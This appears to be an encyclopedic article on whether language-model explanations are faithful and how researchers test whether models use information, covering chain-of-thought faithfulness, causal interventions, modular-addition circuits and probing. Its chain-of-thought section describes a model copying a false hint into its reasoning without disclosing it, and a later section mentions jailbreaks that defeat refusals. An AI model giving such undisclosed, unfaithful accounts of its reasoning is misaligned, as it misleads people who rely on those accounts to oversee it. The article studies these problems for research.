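# Faithfulness of language-model explanations and evidence that a model uses a reasoning process

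## What do "faithful" and "uses" mean?

In research on artificial intelligence, the faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it describes the process that produced a system's output. Faithfulness matters a great deal for large language models because they can write fluent accounts of the steps that supposedly led them to an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents cases in which developers of medical, legal and driving systems presented such text as the reason for a decision. Researchers also examine the models' internals and write their own descriptions of the computation. Either kind of account can convince a careful reader and still be wrong about what happened. A related question is whether a model "uses" particular information or a method of reasoning, since a model can contain information that plays no part in its answer.

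### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which takes in a long list of numbers and outputs another. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The activations start as the input, a⁽⁰⁾ = x, and layer l computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where f⁽ˡ⁾ contains weights set by training. At the end, the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

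A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. These steps become input for generating later tokens, so they may be part of the computation as well as a description of it.

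The chain of thought, read as a description, is the model's own explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start from the activations instead, and might conclude, for example, that a certain group of components finds the hypotenuse. Their explanations are not automatically accurate either, so they have to meet the same standard as the model's. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that some methods for visualising a network's features produce compelling pictures that are only weakly related to the computation.

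### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual statement of that standard. It separates faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find the explanation. For example, someone could train a second program on human-written explanations and have it comment on the model's decisions. Its comments would probably sound good, but nothing in the setup would tie them to how the model decides.

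In their example of the danger, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it leads the judge to give the prediction more legal weight than is justified.

Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Showing that people work better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model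 decides. Comparing an explanation with a textbook solution has a similar flaw, since it rewards the explanation for matching what the model should have done.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a long enough search will find an input for which it is unfaithful. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task or range of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

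Jacovi and Goldberg could not supply an agreed meaning for "reasoning process". Many of the tests they surveyed assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They stated this assumption without arguing for it, and it is hard to accept, because two programs can sort every list into the same order by quite different procedures. A definition based only on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish those programs, which is one reason why later work defines faithfulness in terms of causes.

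### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation that produced the output. A causal abstraction is a simplified model of causes and effects whose parts correspond to parts of the real system, so the effect of a change in the simplified model predicts the effect of the matching change in the real system. They break this requirement into four conditions.

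The first, causal relevance, applies to individual steps. If negating a written step leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant and does not belong in the explanation.

Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the stated reasoning. A person with an ulterior motive can recite a valid argument that had no influence on their decision, and a model's stated reasoning can likewise have no influence on its answer. Barez and colleagues return to the triangle and add the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. A model may copy that line into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning where the line came from. The answer then comes from the hint, even though it appears to come from the written derivation.

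Completeness requires the explanation to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. The model with the false hint fails here too.

Finally, soundness means that the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the constraints of the law. Barez and colleagues write that this is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly. If a model reached 32 by adding incorrectly, an accurate record of its reasoning has to include the mistake, and correcting it would make the record less faithful. Yet a few lines later they call all four conditions "jointly necessary", which does not fit well with their earlier statement. They also leave soundness out of their short summary, in which a faithful explanation identifies all causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. The more consistent reading is that soundness may be desirable in the model's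 reasoning, but the faithfulness of the explanation depends on the other three conditions.

A chain of thought need not put every internal operation into words to be faithful, because a causal abstraction covers only the causally important parts of a system. For example, the triangle solution doesn't mislead readers by omitting how the model multiplied 12 by 12. If a chain of thought omits a shortcut that ran alongside otherwise working steps, Barez and colleagues treat it as "lossy, not false", and as useful once someone has validated it.

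Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, even when it omits a hint that changed the answer. They reason that a language model spreads its computation over many components working at once, so a sentence-by-sentence narrative has to compress it and select from it. They suggest that, in practice, an explanation has enough detail if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. They accept that an explanation could pass this test without mentioning the hint.

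The disagreement is over when an omission becomes a misdescription. In the triangle case, a reader of the chain of thought could predict the answer 32, but would also expect 32 if the hint were removed, and would probably be wrong. Such an omission misleads readers about what caused the answer, so the stricter view of Barez and colleagues seems right here. Zaman and Srivastava are right, though, that an omission does not by itself make the stated steps false.

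### Four claims about what a model does

The word "uses" causes a different problem, because people apply it to findings of very different strength. We can use the triangle to distinguish these findings.

A model that answers 30 cm has shown that it can do the task, at least for this triangle, but the answer does not reveal its method. Kim and Kim (2026) observe in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that the same success can come from a general principle, a memorised pattern, a brittle rule of thumb or a long search through candidate answers.

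Suppose a researcher uses a probe (a small trained predictor) to read the number 13 from the model's activations before the model writes it. This shows that the information is present, or decodable, but the model might not use it. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in two models that reason through internal vectors instead of written steps. Earlier work had taken certain patterns in those vectors, including decodable arithmetic, as signs of an internal reasoning mechanism. Aswal and colleagues found the same patterns in control models that lacked the proposed mechanism, and the patterns did not consistently affect behaviour.

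To show that the information affects the output, the researcher has to change that information. If overwriting the activations that carry 13 with activations that carry 15 moves the answer from 30 to 32, the model depends on that number. Philosophers also distinguish carrying information from using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports two criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: the activations must bear information about some property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. The second criterion is circular as a definition of use because it includes the word itself. Hu and colleagues suggest a practical test, in which researchers selectively remove or change the information and check whether the later computation changes as expected.

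The strongest claim is that the model carries out a named process, in this case that it applies Pythagoras's theorem. The experiment that replaces 13 with 15 does not establish this, because a model that had memorised the well-known triple 5, 12, 13 would also represent 13 and would also answer 32 after the swap. If the model squares the legs and adds the results, it should compute 169, and overwriting that with 225 should change the hypotenuse to 15 and the perimeter to 32. If it recalls the triple, its answer should not depend on any representation of 169. Hu and colleagues describe this as the step from causal relevance to causal role, in which one states what operation a component performs and derives predictions that rival accounts would not share. They add a further step of working out how the components depend on one another, because a mechanism includes these dependencies as well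 as the parts and their roles.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) draws similar distinctions in asking whether models represent futures they do not choose. It also cautions that a failure to detect information is evidence only about the instrument and models tested, and does not show that the information is absent.

Doubting how a model reached an answer is also no reason to doubt its ability. A model that recalls the triple has still found the right perimeter. Whether it could also handle legs of 5.3 cm and 11.9 cm is a separate question about its ability, which we could test with more triangles.

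### Association, intervention and counterfactual

How strong a claim can be depends on how the researcher got the evidence. The standard classification, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts causal questions into three levels. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) calls these levels seeing, doing and imagining, and states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the levels to language models, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

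At the level of association, the researcher only observes. They collect prompts, note whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0), and record the activations h at some layer. If knowing h improves the prediction of y, so that p(y | h) differs from p(y), then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal. The same correlation could arise if an earlier layer detected something else, such as alarming words, that affected both h and, by a separate route, the decision to refuse.

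In an intervention, the researcher replaces the activations h with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares the refusal rate with the ordinary one. Pearl's notation for this is p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks a value set from outside. If the rate changes, intervening at that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, so the link is more than a correlation. This does not show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network may also be able to produce refusals. The result also may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals.

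A counterfactual question is about one event that has already happened. For example, if a user jailbroke the model with a particular prompt, would a certain change in the activations have made it refuse on that occasion? The similar question about intervention can have a different answer because a model picks its tokens partly at random.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual. Suppose a model's reply begins with either "Sure" or "Sorry", with scores of 2 and 1. Softmax then gives "Sorry" a probability of 27%. Editing the activations raises its score to 1.6 and its probability to 40%. This intervention tells us how often new runs would begin with "Sorry", but not whether a particular run that began with "Sure" would have changed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, answer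 such questions by separating the randomness from the rest of the computation. Their method adds an independent random number to each token's score and picks the token with the largest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the softmax probabilities. The method can then reuse the random numbers from the original run and change only the scores. The reply changes to "Sorry" if the total for "Sure" was only slightly larger, and otherwise stays the same. With the scores above, about 18% of the runs that began with "Sure" would have begun with "Sorry", compared with 40% of new runs.

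Nobody normally records those random numbers, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer which values are compatible with the text the model produced. Their answer also depends on which causal model they assume, because two causal models can predict the same effects for every intervention and still give different counterfactuals. They defend the Gumbel version by citing precedent and its simplicity.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that most "counterfactual" claims about the insides of language models are really claims about interventions. In their audit of 50 papers, about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This conclusion may be too severe if a counterfactual is read narrowly, as a claim about what would have happened in a single run. A researcher who controls the random draw can run the same prompt again with one vector changed and see whether the model refuses,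 which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug. Joshi and colleagues leave open when such an experiment amounts to a true counterfactual. Even a clear result would hold only for that run. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful. Answering that requires knowing which activations amount to recognising harm and what else in the network would have changed along with them.

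## Can answers alone show how a model reasoned?

Most people who use a language model see only its answers, and, as with the triangle, these usually fit more than one account of the method equally well. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. More testing often helps, because rival procedures may give different answers on an input that nobody has tried yet. But two procedures can also give the same answer on every possible input, as in the well-studied case of small networks trained on clock arithmetic.

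### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with p = 59. They found two that reached 100% accuracy but seemed to calculate differently.

Both networks represent the numbers as points on a circle. The number a is at the angle θₐ = 360° × k × a / p, where k is a whole number that emerges in training. With p = 12 and k = 1, the points are arranged like the hours on a clock face, 30° apart.

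The Clock algorithm adds the angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. It gives each candidate answer c the score cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is correct.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. The number 10 is at (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, and doubling the line's angle gives 30°, the angle of 1. The score for a candidate answer c is |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c). The extra factor, |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|, is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one scores highest unless it is zero.

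| Pair | Correct answer | Its Clock score | Its Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on the last pair. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate scores zero. The pairs 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, have the same midpoint but different answers. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some come close. The trained Pizza network handles these by using several circles with different values of k, so numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle and 100% with six.

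Someone could ask both networks all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions and still not know which network used which method. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by looking at the scores behind the answers. In the Pizza network, the correct answer's score depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the extra factor predicts. To measure this, they divided the average spread of those scores among pairs with the same difference by their spread over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

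### When are two procedures the same?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed whether those two networks really differ. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded the original trained networks and examined whole groups of neurons. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group, and the points formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm uses. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

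They did find a real difference in a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of blending them first. Its neurons needed four dimensions because they kept the position of each number separately. On the clock face, such a network could distinguish 1 and 7 from 2 and 8, even though both pairs have the same midpoint. So networks can still compute the same sums in different ways, even if Zhong and colleagues misdescribed one of them.

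Whether two routes count as the same procedure depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which narrows down the answer by combining several rough groupings of the numbers. They compare the abstract algorithm to a standard method for searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

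Networks that learn the same algorithm can also differ in how they spread it across neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed how training distributes its corrections among neurons. The networks learned the same algorithm, but it was spread over the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 neurons in one case and about 254 in the other. Accuracy on new pairs was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6%. The more concentrated version later learned subtraction about twice as fast, but the other performed better after the researchers deleted neurons. Predicting the effects of retraining or damage therefore requires knowing how the algorithm is spread across neurons.

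### What answers can rule out

It is easier to rule out a procedure from a model's answers than to identify the one it used. If a procedure predicts answers that the model does not give, that is evidence against the model using it. For example, a network that correctly adds 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock is not using the Pizza algorithm with a single circle like the one above.

Mistakes are especially useful for telling procedures apart because different procedures tend to fail on different inputs. The complete Clock and Pizza networks made no mistakes, so Zhong and colleagues had to weaken them by leaving only one circle in each. The Pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

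Testing a model on new cases can rule out memorisation. Sager and colleagues trained networks on 60% of the 961 possible pairs for p = 31 and kept the rest for testing. Such a network can answer the training pairs almost perfectly for a long time while failing nearly all the test pairs, and then abruptly improve on the test pairs. Its answers to the training pairs are the same before and after this change, so only the test pairs show that it no longer relies on a table of memorised sums.

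New cases are harder to find for a language model, which has trained on a vast amount of text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, invented rules for fictional languages that conflict with familiar patterns of text. They described the rules without giving sample outputs, and collected 50 responses per rule from each of five model setups. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. This is good evidence against the view that models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. It does not identify the process the models used, and Zimmerman and colleagues concede that there is no sharp line between superficial and abstract patterns. A critic could therefore argue that the models used patterns that are only slightly less superficial.

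### Competence and performance

Another approach is to change a problem's wording without changing its answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) bases such a test on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying knowledge of a rule, and performance, what someone does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, a fluent speaker can know a language's grammar and still garble a long sentence.

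Each of their problems describes a line of people through shuffled comparisons between neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A matching version rewrites some of the comparisons ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them all again. Jiang and Zhai tested six models on 200 pairs of problems at each of nine sizes, from 4 to 1,024 people, with the models' extended reasoning switched off or set to a minimum.

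At 1,024 people, the older model GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.7%. Its average accuracy over the two versions was 73.1%. If its answers to the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 53% of the time, so success on one version only weakly predicted success on the other.

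Wording also affected accuracy. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy over all sizes fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the original left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. These results count against the idea that GPT-4.1 turns every problem into the same abstract order and answers from that alone. But Qwen3.5-27B did better with "left" and "right".

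Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it answers every version of every problem correctly. This standard is demanding, since even a person who fully understands "in front of" would make mistakes with 1,023 shuffled comparisons. The failures show that GPT-4.1 does not apply the ordering rule reliably, but they do not show that it lacks the rule. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that the failures also do not show whether the model misread a sentence, failed to find the relevant one or drew the wrong conclusion. A perfect score would establish reliability only for the kinds of problems tested.

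### What fits into a single pass

A network's architecture can also rule out some procedures. A model that answers "yes" or "no" immediately has only a fixed number of layers to compute the answer. If it has 100 layers and can follow at most one comparison per layer, it cannot follow 1,023 comparisons one after another before answering. If it still answers reliably, it must be using a different procedure.

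The model could reach the answer in at least two ways. It could join neighbouring comparisons in parallel, doubling the length of the joined stretches each round, which would take only ten rounds for 1,024 people. It could also use a shortcut that Jiang and Zhai point out in their own test. The questions are always about the two people at the ends of the order, so if Amy is one of them and is in front of anyone, she is in front of everyone. A single comparison involving Amy is enough to answer the question, so a correct answer at 1,024 people is no evidence that the model worked through the chain.

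Written reasoning relaxes the limit by giving the model more passes. Over sizes up to 1,024, GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original questions correctly with reasoning off and 99.9% at high reasoning effort. In a separate test using problems with 2,048 people, the high-effort setting scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the matching version. That test also changed how the problems were presented, so their length may not be the only reason for the lower scores. The improvement from written reasoning shows that the extra computation helped, but the model could have used it to follow the chain, look for the decisive comparison or check a guess.

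### Does the test measure reasoning?

A test has construct validity if there is good evidence that its scores measure what people say they measure. High scores alone are not such evidence. Jiang and Zhai cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5 did better on two logic benchmarks when told to avoid logical reasoning, so its scores probably didn't measure just logical reasoning.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes tests of moral judgement in which models appeared to prefer saving more lives and to put humans before animals. When other researchers changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed. A moral preference should not depend on such labels. Lin argues that stronger claims need more evidence. Showing that a model is accurate and reliable may be enough to justify using it to sort text, but a claim about its reasoning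 also needs what psychologists call response-process evidence, which is evidence that the answers come from the kind of process the interpretation assumes.

Not everyone agrees that validity requires this. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. On the causal account, the ability must exist in the model, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores. The nomological account, which Freiesleben prefers, defines an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and tasks. For example, reasoning scores should correlate with results on logic puzzles, planning problems and tests of working memory.

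On the nomological account, "this benchmark measures reasoning" could be true because the scores fit the expected pattern, whatever process produced them. Freiesleben sees this as an advantage, since researchers have so far linked internal components mainly to narrow behaviours. The account is a reasonable way to describe abilities, but a benchmark validated this way cannot also be evidence that a model follows a particular procedure.

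### A correct proof and how the model found it

Answers alone don't show how a model reasoned, even when the answer is certain and the achievement is extraordinary. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

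The Lean check settles that the result is right. Lean's checker starts from basic logical axioms and checks the argument for gaps, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. It does not examine how anyone found the argument, so a proof found by insight and one found by an enormous search would both pass. Claude had no published proof to copy, which rules out the simplest kind of recall but leaves many other possibilities.

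Mathematicians will learn more by studying the proof, but mainly about why the hypothesis is true. A finished proof can leave out the failed attempts and the reasons for trying one idea before another. Alpöge says his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, which may record some of this. But those pages may not accurately describe what happened inside the model, so the question of faithfulness remains.

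### Why internal findings need behaviour

Researchers who look inside a model still need to study its behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal findings are hard to interpret without knowing what the system does in a range of situations. They borrow two examples from neuroscience. Someone who studied a feather in isolation would be unlikely to discover flight. Researchers studying weakly electric fish had been applying electrical signals to the whole fish, until they watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produce much more localised signals. When they tried such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

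Friedman and Duede apply this to claims that language models have beliefs. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a defence lawyer might accept a client's innocence in court. Either state can guide what someone says, and a probe that separates true statements from false ones might succeed in both cases. But a belief should respond to evidence and stay fairly stable when the stakes change, whereas acceptance can vary with the stakes. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does.

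This is a strong argument against naming an internal state on the basis of a probe alone. The modular addition research supports it too, since Zhong and colleagues could interpret the circles only because they knew the networks were adding. But behaviour alone cannot show what happens inside a network, because networks that give the same answer to every possible question can still differ internally.

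## Does a model use what can be read from its activations?

Much of the evidence that models can leave decodable information unused comes from studies of grammar in earlier language models, done between about 2019 and 2022. The same problem now affects claims to have found the features that carry out a model's reasoning.

### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations carry the grammatical number of a noun, that is, whether it is singular or plural. We run the model on thousands of sentences, save the activations h for each noun at one layer, and label the nouns. We then train a probe to predict the labels from most of the saved activations and test it on the rest. The model itself does not change. A linear probe computes

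p(plural | h) = σ(θᵀh + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list θ, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability.

A probe's accuracy means little until we know how well guessing would do. For example, in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to label the names of people, places and other entities, and it was right for 93.5% of words. But always guessing the most common label would have been right for 86.1%.

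Accuracy also ignores how confident the probe is. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, use a measure called V-information, which takes confidence into account:

I_V(R → N) = H_V(N) − H_V(N | R)

Here R stands for the activations, N for the property, and V for the family of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. H_V(N) is the lowest average surprise, log(1/q(n)), that any probe in V can achieve without seeing the activations, where q(n) is the probability it gives to the correct label. H_V(N | R) is the same quantity when the probes see the activations. If half the nouns are plural, the average surprise without the activations is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the remaining surprise is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits, so 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits are extractable.

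The result depends on the family of probes. Imagine two activations that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a property that is true when they match. A linear probe extracts 0 bits, because neither activation alone carries information about the property. A probe with one hidden layer can extract the whole bit. But allowing every possible probe would not solve the problem. Lasri and colleagues cite a proof that, under a weak assumption, the activations contain as much information about such a property as the original sentence does. A powerful enough probe could therefore do the grammatical analysis itself.

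### Decoded perfectly, never used

A property can be perfectly decodable from a model's activations and still have no effect on its answer. For example, a very small model could sort film reviews into positive and negative using two activations. The first, h₁, is +1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. The second, h₂, is +1 for praise and −1 for criticism. The model's score is 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂, so tense has no effect on it, and the model answers "positive" when the score is above zero.

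| Review | h₁ (tense) | h₂ (opinion) | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved it" | +1 | +1 | +1 | positive |
| "I love it" | −1 | +1 | +1 | positive |
| "I hated it" | +1 | −1 | −1 | negative |
| "I hate it" | −1 | −1 | −1 | negative |

A probe on h₁ identifies the tense every time. But h₁ has a weight of zero in the score, so changing it never changes the answer. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) proves with a similar construction that decodability does not imply use. By its definition, a model uses a property M if P(output | do(M = m₁)) differs from P(output | do(M = m₂)) for some pair of values.

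A correlation between the property and the model's answer would not show that the model uses the property. Suppose that 45 of 50 past-tense reviews are negative and 45 of 50 present-tense reviews are positive. Tense then predicts the model's answer 90% of the time, even though its weight is zero.

It is safer to infer that a model does not use information when its activations lack it. Lasri and colleagues call extractability "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for use. Later layers can only work with what earlier ones pass on, so if all the activations that feed the answer, taken together, contain nothing about tense, the answer cannot depend on tense. If a probe fails at one layer and one word, the information may still take another path, or it may have a form the probe cannot read, as with the two matching activations.

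Large models can also contain information that they fail to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model chose the wrong candidate answer. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe can score well by memorising. For example, "cat" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that identifies each word and memorises one part of speech for it will usually be right. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained probes to predict these tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy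 on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags but also 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

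The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4), so the higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which would help a probe to memorise.

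Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs by counting the bits required to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. According to a summary by Truong (2026) in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, accuracy at one layer was 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to send and the random ones took 470.

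A probe can have low selectivity without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Activations that clearly identify each word make any labelling of words easier to learn, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the activations. Low selectivity is still a useful warning, but it cannot completely separate the effects of the two.

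### Information that the task does not need

Even if information is in a model's activations, the model may not need it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set of 69,652 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of ordinary pairs.

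In one experiment, a probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy in a model trained on a task where tense was useless, and with 82.9% accuracy in a model trained where tense could be useful. Guessing would have scored 50%. The results were similarly close for the grammatical number of the subject and object.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense in the same design fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and again nearly the same whether or not tense could help.

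They then tested whether a probe could detect information with no possible linguistic use. They trained a new network to detect whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information, although they did the task about as well. High probe accuracy may therefore partly reflect how much spare capacity a network has.

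### Removing the information

A more direct test of use is to remove the information and see whether the model does worse. Elazar and colleagues call this amnesic probing. They first train a linear probe, whose weights θ define a direction in the space of activations. They then subtract the part of each activation vector that lies along that direction:

h′ = h − (θᵀh / ‖θ‖²) θ

For example, if h = (3, 4) and θ = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4), and a probe can no longer learn anything from the first number. Other directions may carry information about the same property, so the researchers train a new probe and repeat the process until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

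Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that was trained to fill in hidden words and has 768 activations per word at each layer. They measured how often it still predicted the right word, which it did about 94% of the time before any removal. Because removing any directions might harm its predictions, they also tested removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
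|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Information about where a phrase starts was easy to decode, but removing it did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the predictions depended on something in the removed directions. To check that this was the part of speech and not something correlated with it, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels again and retrained the final step, and accuracy recovered to 97.3%.

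The conclusion that grammatical relations matter has weaker support. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. Supplying the correct relations restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the procedure had probably removed other information too.

Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with the damage from removing a property. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation in general, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

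The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In the original experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it slightly less, to 57.5%. The original finding therefore applies only to predicting a visible word, and only to the point in the network where the information was removed.

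### Does BERT use its encoding of grammatical number?

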